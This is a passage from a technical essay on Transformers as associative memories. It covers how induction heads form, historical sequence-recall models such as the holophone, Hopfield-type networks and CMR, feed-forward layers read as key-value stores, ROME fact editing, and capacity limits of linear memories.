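In "a1 e5 c3 a?", the key at the 1 can then contain the key for a without relying on an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning that they had previously lacked, and two-layer models developed it sooner. This is good evidence that one-layer models fall short because they lack shifted keys, but it is weaker evidence about large models, which might use other mechanisms as well.

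The second intervention removed individual heads from trained models. Olsson and colleagues ran the model once and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again with the same attention weights but set one head's output to zero. This isolates the head's direct contribution because its removal can't change where later heads attend. In small models without feed-forward networks, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing one of the other heads usually raised the in-context learning score, probably because the damaged model had to rely more on earlier text for tokens it could otherwise have predicted.

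They removed heads only in the small models, since the cost rises faster than the size of the model. Their own assessment of the evidence reflects this:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward networks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

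The existence of induction heads is well established, but the evidence that they account for most in-context learning is weakest for the largest models, which are the ones people use. Tom Lieberum found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

### Why they appear suddenly

The same jump occurs in much smaller experiments. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Transformers trained on an in-context learning task suddenly reached almost zero loss and 99.99 per cent accuracy as induction circuits formed. When the researchers then cut the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output but preserved what those heads passed to the second layer, accuracy fell only to 99.98 per cent. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had improved the predictions directly, so the network seems to have started with a simpler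 method and later replaced it.

Part of the explanation is probably that the two heads are of little use without each other. A mark that says "preceded by a" doesn't help until another head looks for it, and looking for marks doesn't help until they exist. Suppose that the match score is $uw$, where $u$ is the strength of the mark and $w$ is how strongly the second head responds to it. Training then changes $u$ at a rate proportional to $w$, and $w$ at a rate proportional to $u$. If both start at 0.01 and nothing slows their growth, each tenfold increase takes the same time:

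| $u$ and $w$ | Match score | Attention on the correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 31% |
| 10 | 100 | Nearly 100% |

Both strengths grow steadily, but the attention hardly changes until near the end. Real training involves more parts, including the copying matrices, but it can produce a long plateau and then a sudden improvement for the same reason.

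*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measured how long the plateau lasts when a Transformer learns associative recall. The results fit the formula

$$T = 0.55\,V^{0.79}\,P^{2.25},$$

where $V$ is the number of different tokens and $P$ the number of pairs in each string. Doubling the number of different tokens makes the wait about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it about 4.8 times as long. With more pairs, the network's attention starts out more thinly spread, so a slight improvement in matching has less effect on its predictions.

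The training data also affect whether the circuit appears. If the letter *a* always went with 1, a network could store that pair in its trained weights and ignore the rest of the string. Abbott and Machta, citing a 2022 paper by Chan and colleagues and a 2023 paper by Reddy, explain that a network tends to learn only one of these two solutions, and that the training data determine which is easier. They used many letters in their experiment to make memorising difficult.

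### Matching more than exact tokens

Some induction heads in large models also match tokens that are similar rather than identical. Olsson and colleagues describe one in the seventh layer of their 40-layer model that helps with translation. Given the same sentence in English and then French, it attends from each French word to the English word whose translation should come next, even when the word order differs. On random tokens it had a high matching score, 0.85 out of 1, but a copying score of only 0.20. The researchers suspected that later layers have to process its output before it becomes a prediction.

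Another head matches words by category. The researchers wrote lines that each contained two words and a number, where the number depended on the categories of the words. At "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but pairs a colour with an animal. On a range of such problems, about 65 per cent of its attention went to lines of the correct type. There were four types, so evenly spread attention would have put about 25 per cent there.

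The basic circuit can do this because a dot product measures degrees of similarity. Suppose that earlier layers give "cat" and its French equivalent "chat" vectors with a dot product of 0.8. In the seven-token example with $\beta = 5$, a query for "chat" would give 90 per cent of the attention to a token marked "preceded by cat". If the text also contained an exact match, the exact match would get 71 per cent and the near match 26 per cent. Such overlap causes crosstalk in a matrix memory, but it is useful when similar cues should lead to similar answers.

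However, the researchers chose these heads as interesting examples and could not trace the weights behind them. The account of how such heads work is extrapolated from the small models.

Even heads that match exact tokens can also favour nearby ones. Li and colleagues found that the strongest induction head in the smallest version of GPT-2 gave the correct token the highest score but also raised the scores of its neighbours, especially those after it. People show a similar bias when they recall a list of words.

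Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, tried the opposite design. Every query and key becomes a string of $+1$ and $-1$ values, and a head attends only to the most recent key that is identical to the query, or returns zeros if there is none. Very small models of this type learned to recall large numbers of pairs. In language modelling, the bigger models (up to 834 million parameters) only matched ordinary Transformers slightly more than half their size, and they were worse at predicting rare phrases that had occurred earlier. Losing near matches may be one reason, but Brösamle also found problems with the training method that could account for some of the difference. Different words can still match exactly, since earlier layers could give "cat" and "chat" identical keys.

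### The same task in transistors

Abbott and Machta used the letter-and-digit task to test a design for analogue hardware. In their simulated circuit, 444 adjustable resistances replace trained weights. The softmax comes from dividing a fixed current among several transistors, where each one's share depends exponentially on the voltage that controls it. The circuit compares queries and keys with a component whose output current is highest when two voltages are equal, rather than with a dot product.

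Each letter arrives already joined to its digit in a single vector of 12 numbers, so the design needs only one attention layer and omits the previous-token head of the full induction circuit. The circuit receives four pairs and a query. Guessing among the six possible digits is right a sixth of the time, and copying a random digit from the string is right a quarter of the time. In simulation the circuit learned to find the right pair, even when its components passed back only a rough version of the error signal, and it could do so for letters that were not in its training data.

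Abbott and Machta also conjecture that a physical system cannot learn this task efficiently if its parts act on each other equally in both directions and it settles by minimising an energy. Hopfield's network has both properties. When they adapted an energy-based Transformer to the task, it learned to memorise fixed pairs but not to recall new ones from the string. The support so far comes from simulations like this one. The conjecture is also only about learning, so it leaves open whether such a system could do the task if someone set its connections by hand.

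## Which older models does an induction head resemble?

A Hopfield network completes a pattern, whereas an induction head returns what came next in the sequence. The older models that also return the next item are much less well known than Hopfield's. Nobody designed the induction head, so it was not based on any of them, but several use nearly the same formula.

### Replaying a signal from a fragment

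In 1968, a year before the paper on Willshaw's net, Christopher Longuet-Higgins published the holophone, a design for a device that receives part of a stored signal and plays the rest. It is a bank of narrow filters that share an input and an output. Each filter is tuned to one frequency and has its own amplifier. At first all the amplifiers have the same gain, and the device passes signals through unchanged. To store a signal, the device turns up each amplifier in proportion to the energy its filter picked up.

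The gains then record how much of each frequency the signal contained, but not when. The cue supplies the timing. Willshaw derived the output for a signal measured at regular steps, and a slight rearrangement of his equation makes the process easier to see. If $f$ is the stored signal and $c$ is the cue, the recalled signal at time $t$ is proportional to

$$g(t) = \sum_u \Big[\sum_m c(m)\,f(m+u)\Big]\, f(t+u).$$

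The bracket measures how well the cue matches the stored signal when shifted along it by $u$ steps. The factor after the bracket is the continuation of the stored signal from that position. The output is a sum of all possible continuations, each weighted by how well the cue matches the stretch before it. In a random signal, the right position gives by far the best match, but there are so many wrong positions that their combined noise is larger than the signal from the right one.

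Now replace the signal with a string of tokens, each represented by a vector $x_i$, and let the cue be a single token $q$. One step later, the same formula gives

$$\sum_i x_{i+1}\,(x_i \cdot q).$$

The holophone performs linear attention in which each key comes from one token and its value from the next. An induction head also matches a token and retrieves the one after it, but it has a softmax to suppress poor matches, and the holophone has no equivalent.

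The bank of filters would also have been hard to build, in a brain or anywhere else. *Theories of associative recall* (Longuet-Higgins, Willshaw and Buneman, 1970) points out that the filters' frequencies must be spaced more closely than one divided by the signal's duration, and must not drift. A ten-second signal covering the range from 10 to 100 cycles per second would need at least 900 filters. The cue must also arrive at exactly the original tempo. In 1960 the astronomer Archie Roy had described a device that gave almost the same output using delay lines instead of filters, but it also needed the cue to match the original tempo. An induction head avoids this problem because tokens have no tempo.

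Gabor, the inventor of holography, proposed a rival model in *Holographic Model of Temporal Recall* (1968). It was based on triple products of the signal, which he considered a closer analogue of holography. Given a fragment from the middle of a sequence, the model could recall the earlier parts as well as the later ones. People recall the later parts easily but find the earlier parts very difficult, especially in something learned by rote. Gabor argued that a good model of memory has to reproduce the weaknesses of the nervous system as well as its powers, so he revised the model in *Improved Holographic Model of Temporal Recall* (1968).

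The holophone already had this weakness. It plays the rest of the signal in the correct temporal relation to the cue, so it would have to play the earlier part before it received the cue. A Transformer does not have this limit, because a head could find the earlier copy of the current token and read the stored record of which token came before it. Training to predict the next token does little to encourage this, so the training task, rather than the architecture, causes the bias towards what comes next.

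### Two words to find the third

In 1969, the British physiologist Giles Brindley set himself a task that looks much like next-word prediction. His nerve nets had to learn about 100,000 three-word sequences from a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, then supply the third word of a sequence when given the first two.

One word would not be enough of a cue, because with these numbers each word begins ten sequences on average. But only one in a thousand of the 100 million possible word pairs begins a stored sequence, so two words usually identify a single sequence. For the same reason, a head that matches two tokens in a row can be more useful than one that matches a single token. If a text has already mentioned both "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs Weasley", the cue "Mrs" is ambiguous, but the word before it may indicate which name comes next.

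The nets stored the sequences in synapses of the type Hebb proposed. Delay lines and repeater cells held the first word until the second arrived, as the previous-token head does in a Transformer. According to Longuet-Higgins and colleagues, Brindley showed that the design he favoured would not waste a large fraction of its synapses and could still work after losing many cells. Storing the third words alone, about 1.3 million bits, would take at least 1.9 million switches in a net as efficient as Willshaw's.

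A plain Willshaw net can respond wrongly to a two-word cue. Suppose it has one set of key lines for first words and another for second words, and it stores "a b x" and "c d x". The switches from a, b, c and d to x are then all on, so the cue "a d" also produces x, although the net never stored "a d x". Longuet-Higgins and colleagues stated the general rule that if two cues both fire an output line, so does any third cue made up entirely of active lines from those two. An earlier layer of units that respond to combinations, such as the granule cells in Marr's theory of the cerebellum, fixes this. One-layer Transformers produce "keep … in bay" through a similar fault.

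### Networks that move to the next state

Hopfield was interested in sequences from the start. The abstract of his 1982 paper lists "time sequence retention" among the network's abilities, and the paper cites both of Longuet-Higgins's 1968 papers on the holophone. In practice, his sequences were never longer than four states.

The weight rule was not the problem. To his usual outer-product matrix, $S$, Hopfield had added the same kind of term as Amari, which links each pattern to its successor. With both matrices divided by the number of units, $N$, the added term is

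$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu} \xi^{\mu+1}(\xi^{\mu})^{\top}.$$

$S$ holds the network in its current pattern, while $L$ pushes it towards the next one. Multiplying $L$ by a query gives the same sum of successors as the holophone's formula.

In *Temporal sequences with neural networks*, a patent application from December 1986, the physicist David Kleinfeld explained that the breakdown occurs because the network starts to leave each pattern before it has fully reached it. The network never moves if $L$ is weaker than $S$, but if $L$ is stronger, units begin to switch immediately. When units update at random times, those that have switched to the next pattern start to push the network towards the one after that while others are still in the old pattern. The state becomes a mixture of several patterns, which gets worse as the sequence goes on.

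Kleinfeld's solution was to make the push arrive late. Haim Sompolinsky and Ido Kanter proposed the same thing in 1986. In the version by Kleinfeld and Sompolinsky (1988), in *Associative Neural Network Model for the Generation of Temporal Patterns*, the input to the units is in effect

$$h(t) = S\,s(t) + \lambda L\,\bar{s}(t),$$

where $s(t)$ is the current state, $\bar{s}(t)$ is an average of the network's recent states, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. Just after the network enters pattern $\mu$, the average still reflects pattern $\mu-1$. The successor of $\mu-1$ is $\mu$, so at this stage both terms hold the network where it is. As the average catches up, the second term begins to favour $\mu+1$.

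The moment of the switch is easy to calculate. When a fraction $a$ of the average comes from the current pattern and the rest from the previous one, the input is

$$h = \big[1 + \lambda(1-a)\big]\,\xi^{\mu} + \lambda a\,\xi^{\mu+1}.$$

The network switches to the next pattern when $a$ exceeds $(1+\lambda)/2\lambda$. For $\lambda = 2$, this happens when the average is three quarters of the way to the current pattern. For $\lambda = 1$ it never happens, and the network stays in the current pattern. Once the switch begins it is quick, because the fast connections bring the remaining units into the next pattern.

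Kleinfeld and Sompolinsky simulated a network of 100 units with nine patterns: one that stood alone, a cycle of five and a cycle of three. A brief outside signal moved the network from the lone pattern into the longer cycle, and another moved it into the shorter one. The network still behaved this way after up to half of the fast connections and most of the slow ones were removed at random. Their main interest was rhythmic movement. They applied the theory to the small group of nerve cells that controls swimming in the sea slug *Tritonia*, and found the basic swimming rhythm consistent with a simplified version of the model.

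If two sequences share a pattern, this network cannot reliably select the correct successor. Extra connections from patterns further back in the sequence can resolve the ambiguity, as Brindley's second word does. Kleinfeld's patent includes a design with several delays for this purpose.

Once started, the network uses each recalled pattern as the cue for the next. A language model does the same when it feeds its predictions back in as input. But the network stores its sequences in its connections, and it can't learn a new one from the input as it runs unless something changes those connections.

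### A drifting context

Psychologists were working on a different version of the problem, free recall, in which people study a list of words and then say them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another from nearby in the list (temporal contiguity), and more often a later word than an earlier one (forward asymmetry). Gabor had noticed forward asymmetry in sequences learned by rote, but it also occurs in free recall, where nobody asks for the words in sequence.

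Marc Howard and Michael Kahana explained both tendencies in 2002 with the temporal context model. Sean Polyn, Kenneth Norman and Kahana developed it in 2009 into context maintenance and retrieval, usually shortened to CMR. The central idea is a context vector that drifts as the person studies the list. In the simplest case, each new word $f_i$ changes the context $t_i$ by

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta f_i, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{1-\beta^2},$$

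so the context is a blend of recent words in which older ones gradually fade. The word vectors are orthogonal, and the choice of $\rho$ keeps the context at length one.

The model binds each word to the context that was present just before it, using an outer-product memory:

$$M = \sum_i f_i\, t_{i-1}^{\top}.$$

The transpose of this matrix works the other way round and returns a word's context when given the word. Recalling word $j$ therefore restores something of the state of mind in which the person studied it. The restored vector is

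$$(1-\gamma)\,f_j + \gamma\, t_{j-1},$$

where $\gamma$ controls how much comes from the studied context and how much from the word itself. The full model blends this vector into the current context and uses the result as the next query.

A small example shows where the two tendencies come from. Let $\beta = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.8$, and suppose that someone has studied five words and just recalled the third. Using only the restored vector as the query, the match with each word's context is:

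| Word | From the word itself ($\gamma = 0$) | From its old context ($\gamma = 1$) | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 (just recalled) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The old context cues neighbours on both sides equally, because context drifts slowly and nearby words have similar contexts. The forward bias comes from the word itself. Word 3 became part of the context only after the person studied it, so it left a trace in the contexts of words 4 and 5 but not in those of words 1 and 2. When the cue is half old context and half the word itself, word 4 is the most likely to be recalled next.

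If $\beta = 1$, each context is only the previous word. The matrix $M$ then becomes $\sum_i f_i f_{i-1}^{\top}$, the same rule that links each pattern to its successor in the networks of Amari and Kleinfeld. If $\gamma = 0$ as well, the model recalls the list in order without skipping a word. Human recall corresponds to a version of the rule in which each word also has weaker links to words further back.

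### Do induction heads recall like people?

Li and colleagues showed that CMR has the same two-step structure as the version of the induction circuit that looks up a position and then shifts forward. Given a repeated word, the transposed matrix finds its earlier occurrence and returns the context from that point. The matrix $M$ then uses that context to find the word that came next. Both of CMR's matrices are linear attention, so the two models match closely if we treat the context as a label for position. The main difference is that CMR must compute its contexts one after another, while a Transformer has its position labels from the start.

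That correspondence does not cover the better-known version of the circuit, which relies on a previous-token head. Li and colleagues' tests on real models compare behaviour, which alone cannot show which circuit a head uses.

They tested 12 models: the smallest GPT-2, Pythia models of various sizes, and three larger models, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. Each prompt contained 100 common English tokens in random order, followed by the same 100 again. The first copy represented the studied list, and the second represented recall. For each head, they averaged the match scores at each position from five places before the current token's earlier copy to five places after it. They then fitted CMR to the resulting 11-point curve. The head's CMR distance is the remaining error, scaled by the variance of the scores.

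Heads that scored highly on the standard test for induction tended to have small distances. The 20 strongest averaged 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable settings. That gap seems too wide to be reliable. If the scaling uses the variance across the 11 points, a flat line would score about 1, and a narrow bell centred on the next token should do much better. Li and colleagues may not have found the best-fitting bell curves. The CMR fits are good in absolute terms, but CMR is flexible enough that it also fitted a head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token and not to what followed.

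The fitted values of $\beta$ were high but below 1, in a range similar to that of people in recall experiments. In the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, the values rose early, while the models were quickly getting better at the repeated lists. People who recall more words also show stronger clustering. Li and colleagues suggest a common reason, drawing on earlier work on human recall. If memory is noisy, links to several nearby words let recall continue even when the next word is missing.

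Neighbouring positions may get raised scores simply because their labels are similar, which would happen in any head that searches by position, whether or not it helps. The scores are also taken before the softmax, which magnifies differences. After the softmax, the GPT-2 head with the clearest induction behaviour gave most of its attention to the correct token. A head like this would therefore rarely jump from word 3 to word 5, though people often do this when recalling a list.

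Li and colleagues also removed the 10% of heads with the smallest CMR distances and measured in-context learning on 2,000 passages of web text, using the same score as Olsson and colleagues. In most models, this impaired in-context learning more than removing the same number of heads at random, most clearly in GPT-2 and Qwen-7B. The Pythia models showed little in-context learning on these passages even before any heads were removed.

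Li and colleagues acknowledge that this result is hard to interpret, because other heads can compensate for a missing one and the removed heads may matter for some reason other than their resemblance to human memory. One obvious reason is that many of them are induction heads, and removing induction heads was already known to damage in-context learning in small models. A more informative test would compare human-like induction heads with equally strong ones that attend only to the exact successor.

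*Beyond Semantics (2025)* found that Transformers retrieve material best from near the beginning or end of the input. People show the same pattern when recalling lists. The paper also found it in state-space models, which carry forward a state of fixed size instead of a list of past tokens. Since the pattern appears in such different designs, induction heads cannot be the whole explanation for it.

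The strongest causal evidence concerns the order of events. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) studied two Llama-3 models that had to judge which of two passages came earlier in a long text. It identified a direction in the models' internal activity that corresponds to restoring a passage's temporal context. Removing or amplifying this direction while the models were answering substantially changed their accuracy. This supports the idea that Transformers use something like a restored context. Earlier experiments, which removed whole heads, could not provide this support. But judging order is a different task from recalling the next item, so the finding does not show that induction heads work this way.

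### Keys and values in the hippocampus

In the brain, this kind of memory depends on the hippocampus and surrounding areas of the medial temporal lobe. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) cites evidence from patients with amnesia caused by damage there. They fail to restore the temporal context of what they recall, and this failure accompanies their poor memory for events.

Proposals about which brain regions do what are more speculative. Li and colleagues suggest that synapses in the hippocampus could hold CMR's two matrices, and that the drifting context could involve several hippocampal subregions and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Grid-like cells, whose activity repeats at regular intervals of space or time, might supply the position labels that an induction circuit needs. Gershman and colleagues instead propose that keys are stored in the hippocampus and values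 in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. The two proposals may be compatible, since a temporal context could serve as a key. Even if the brain can be described in terms of keys and values, however, it need not compute a softmax over them, since CMR uses outer products instead.

In principle, all the models can store a new association after a single exposure, and they differ more in where they store it. An induction head is unusual because its matching procedure is learned, over billions of tokens, while in the older models it is part of the design.

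| Model | What it matches | What it returns | Where it stores the sequence | Learns in one exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holophone | A stretch of signal | The rest of the signal | Amplifier gains | Yes |
| Brindley's nets | Two words | The third word | Synapses | Yes, if one coincidence is enough to change a synapse |
| Kleinfeld and Sompolinsky's network | An average of recent states | The next pattern | Fast and slow connections | Yes, one addition per pattern and per transition |
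| CMR | A drifting context | A word, usually a near neighbour and more often a later one | Two outer-product matrices | Yes |
| Induction head | The current token, or one like it | The token that followed | The list of keys and values for the current text | Yes for the pair, no for the ability to match |

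## Are a Transformer's weights an associative memory?

A model can complete "Barack" with "Obama" the first time "Barack" appears in a text because the pair is stored in its trained weights. Those weights come from gradient descent, not from Kohonen's rule, so they won't necessarily look like a memory. Researchers have nevertheless found matrices very close to Kohonen's in small networks built for the purpose, though the evidence from large models is less direct.

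### Fixed pairs and new pairs

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers on sequences that mixed two kinds of character pairs. Most characters followed one another with the frequencies found in Shakespeare, so "u" usually came after "q". But each sequence also had a few trigger characters, each always followed by the same character within that sequence. The researchers drew these pairs afresh for each sequence. A network can store the Shakespeare frequencies in its weights, but it has to get the trigger pairs from the sequence it is processing.

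A two-layer network predicted the character after a repeated trigger with over 99 per cent accuracy when every sequence used the same triggers, and 95 per cent when the triggers varied. A one-layer network reached about 55 per cent. When the triggers were always the same, the induction head responded only to those characters, which suggests that its weights had stored which triggers to look for.

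To find out what each matrix stored, Bietti and colleagues simplified the network. They gave every character and position a random vector of 128 numbers and kept these vectors fixed. Two such vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.09, close enough to orthogonal for an outer-product memory to work well. They then trained only four matrices, and worked out a set of links that would solve the task:

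| Matrix | What it links |
|---|---|
| First-layer attention | Each position to the one before it |
| Second-layer attention | The mark "preceded by a" to the token a, for every trigger |
| Second-layer output | Each token, in the form the head copies, to a prediction of that token |
| Feed-forward | Each token to the tokens that usually follow it |

Every matrix in the table is a sum of outer products, the form that Kohonen and Anderson published in 1972. An induction head is therefore three of these memories in sequence, with a softmax after each of the first two. The new pair stays in the list of keys and values, while "Barack" and "Obama" would be in the feed-forward matrix.

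Writing a weight matrix as a sum of outer products does little to show that it is an associative memory, because any matrix has that form if the embeddings span the whole space. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* also points out that we can express any linear layer trained by gradient descent in terms of its training examples. The test is whether the right pairs have the largest weights in the sum. Bietti and colleagues therefore fed each key into a trained matrix and counted how often the correct value scored highest among the candidates. By this measure, the trained matrices came close to the ideal ones. Late in training, the output and feed-forward matrices moved slightly away from the ideal, perhaps because the feed-forward matrix had begun to use signals from the induction head.

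The learning rule also differs from Kohonen's. When the current token is $z$, a gradient step changes the feed-forward matrix in proportion to

$$\sum_k \big(p(k \mid z) - \hat{p}(k \mid z)\big)\, u_k\, e_z^{\top},$$

where $e_z$ is the vector for $z$, $u_k$ is the output vector for a possible next token $k$, $p$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ is the model's. Kohonen's rule adds the same product every time a pair occurs. Here the additions shrink to nothing as the predictions become correct, which is closer to the delta rule.

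The network learned the Shakespeare frequencies first and the induction head later. Bietti and colleagues found the order within the induction head by freezing some matrices for the first 300 steps. The output matrix had to learn first, because training the attention matrices without it achieved nothing. It can learn early because attention starts out evenly spread, so the head returns an average of everything in the sequence. That average always includes the character that should follow a repeated trigger, but it need not include most others. Once the output matrix can turn a copied token into a prediction, attending to the right token becomes useful, so the second-layer attention learns to do it, followed by the first-layer attention.

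### When the text and the training disagree

Since the layers add their outputs together, a trained pair and a pair from the text can compete. In December 2024 Wang and Sato calculated the result for a two-layer network built from ideal matrices like these. After the token $q$, the score of a possible next token $v$ is approximately

$$\ln \pi(v \mid q) + \tau\,\frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability learned in training, $f(v)$ is the number of times $v$ has followed $q$ in the text, and $\tau$ is the strength of the induction head.

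Suppose that "Smith" followed "Mrs" in 10 per cent of training cases and "Dursley" in 0.1 per cent. The weights alone give them scores of $-2.3$ and $-6.9$. If "Dursley" is the only name that has followed "Mrs" in the passage, it gets all of $\tau$ and outscores "Smith" when $\tau$ is greater than 4.6. If "Weasley" has followed "Mrs" equally often, "Dursley" gets only half of $\tau$, so it outscores "Smith" only when $\tau$ is greater than 9.2.

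Wang and Sato tested the formula on a small Transformer trained on capitals and their countries. Their prompts paired a capital with two words that the model had not learned to link to it. As the proportions of the two words changed, the model's prediction switched from one to the other near the point where they were equally common. The model gave answers from its training more often when the words were equally common, as the formula predicts, but also when one word had nearly all the occurrences, which the formula does not predict.

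### Facts in the feed-forward layers

Facts are harder to store than pairs of characters because the cue usually has two parts, a subject and a relation. Suppose Ann was born in Paris and died in London, while Ben was born in London and died in Paris. If the query is the sum of a vector for the person and a vector for the relation, a linear memory scores each city by adding the person's contribution to the relation's. The memory gets Ann's facts right only if "born" favours Paris over London by more than "died" does. Ben's facts require the opposite, so no matrix can get all four facts right. Bietti and colleagues mention this limit and suggest that feed-forward layers with a non-linear step could overcome it.

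Real feed-forward layers have such a step. Leaving out constant terms, their output is

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

where $f$ is typically a function that suppresses negative numbers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read each of the $m$ hidden units as one stored pair, with $k_i$ as the key and $v_i$ as the value. A unit can respond to "Ann" and "born" together but to neither alone, much as the granule cells in Marr's theory of the cerebellum respond to combinations of inputs. The number of units is usually four times the length of the vectors, which gives 2,048 pairs per layer in the original Transformer.

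The feed-forward layer's formula is nearly the same as attention's, except that the weights on the values need not sum to 1 and the keys and values are learned in training instead of computed from the text. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Vaswani and colleagues had already pointed out this interpretation in 2017. In 2019, Sukhbaatar and colleagues moved the feed-forward key-value pairs into the attention layer, as permanent entries alongside those computed from the text.

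Geva and colleagues proposed that each key detects a pattern in the text and each value represents the tokens likely to come next. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives some support to the idea that these units are meaningful. It compares them with features found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break a model's activity into understandable parts.

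### Editing a fact

If a feed-forward layer is an associative memory, rewriting a single key-value pair should change a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* with a method called ROME. They treated the layer's second matrix as a linear associative memory, citing Kohonen and Anderson. Geva and colleagues treat each hidden unit as a separate key, whereas Meng and colleagues use the activity of all the hidden units together as the key, so many facts share the same connections.

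To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME takes as its key $k_*$ the hidden activity at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". Gradient descent then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Eiffel Tower is a". The last step changes the matrix so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$ and the other pairs change as little as possible:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}, \qquad C = \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}$$

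The sum in $C$ runs over the keys already in use. If $C$ were the identity matrix, this would be the delta rule for a key of length one. The factor $C^{-1}$ turns the change away from directions that other keys use heavily.

The lookalikes from earlier, Ann with face $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and Ben with face $(1,\ 0)$, show why this helps. The pseudoinverse gave a matrix that returned both names exactly. Now let Ben change his name from $(1,\ -1)$ to $(-1,\ -1)$. The delta rule stores his new name correctly, but Ann's face then returns $(-0.2,\ 1)$ instead of $(1,\ 1)$. ROME's formula gives

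$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which returns the right name for both. Ann's name survives because the row $(-2,\ 1.5)$ is orthogonal to her face.

With only two keys in two dimensions, an edit to one pair can use a direction that leaves the other pair unchanged. When a layer has more keys than dimensions, an edit will generally disturb some of the other pairs. AlphaEdit, a later method described in *SUIT* (2025), tries to protect existing knowledge by projecting each change onto directions that the existing keys do not use, but the number of these directions is limited.

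Edits can also change too little. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy, but the edit may leave the country unchanged if the weights store it as a separate pair. *TANSAR* (2026) describes two later methods, GLAME and MAKE, designed to account for connected facts. Its own method stores edits in a correlation matrix memory outside the model's weights. This memory is a sum with a separate term for each edit, so users can trace an edit's effect on what the memory passes to the model.

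A successful edit is weak evidence about how the model originally stored the fact, because the formula can make any matrix return any chosen value for one key, whatever the matrix did before. The formula isn't specific to Transformers either. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to several matrices in Mamba, a state-space model. An edit is better evidence if it carries over to rewordings of the fact and leaves unrelated facts unchanged.

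### How many pairs fit in a matrix?

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) studies a $d \times d$ matrix that links each of $N$ random keys to its own random value. Recall is correct if the right value scores higher than the other $N-1$. The paper proves that a sum of outer products can store a number of pairs proportional to $d^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. The limit is $d$ pairs when the keys and values are exactly orthogonal, but random ones can exceed it because choosing the highest score removes the effect of most crosstalk, as the threshold did in Willshaw's net.

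Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that the best possible matrix reaches its limit, for large $d$, at

$$d^2 = 2N\ln N.$$

A rough argument explains the formula. If the scores are scaled so that the right value gets about 1, crosstalk gives each wrong value a random score with a typical size of $\sqrt{N}/d$. The largest of $N$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ times that size. Recall begins to fail when this largest score reaches 1.

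The plain sum needs $d^2$ to be about $8N\ln N$. Its correct scores also vary at random, so the lowest falls about as far below 1 as the strongest competitor rises above 0. The crosstalk must then be half as large, which takes four times as many weights. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found that the best matrix avoids this by lifting every correct score just above its strongest competitor. For $d = 1{,}024$, the formulas give about 48,600 pairs for the best matrix and 13,750 for the plain sum. These figures are rough because the formulas become accurate very slowly as $d$ grows. In experiments, trained matrices stored more than the theory predicted.

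Facts in real text are not equally common, so a memory does best to store the most frequent ones. In 2023 Vivien Cabannes and colleagues worked out how the error then depends on the size of the memory and the amount of training data, a result that *A Tale of Tails* (2024) restates. Suppose that the $i$-th most common key occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. After $T$ training examples, the error of the best storage rule is of order

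$$d^{-(\alpha-1)} + T^{-(1-1/\alpha)}.$$

The first term is the total frequency of the keys that don't fit, if the memory holds about the $d$ most common keys. The second is the total frequency of keys too rare to have appeared in training. With $\alpha = 2$, halving the first term requires doubling the dimension, and halving the second requires four times as much data. This memory holds about $d$ pairs instead of $d^2$ because many keys share a small number of values, so the crosstalk from keys with the same value adds up instead of partly cancelling.

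### Bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much whole language models store by training them on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, which together with the pronoun contain 47.6 bits. From a model's loss on the names and facts alone, they calculated how many bits it must have stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the biographies of about 3.8 million people.

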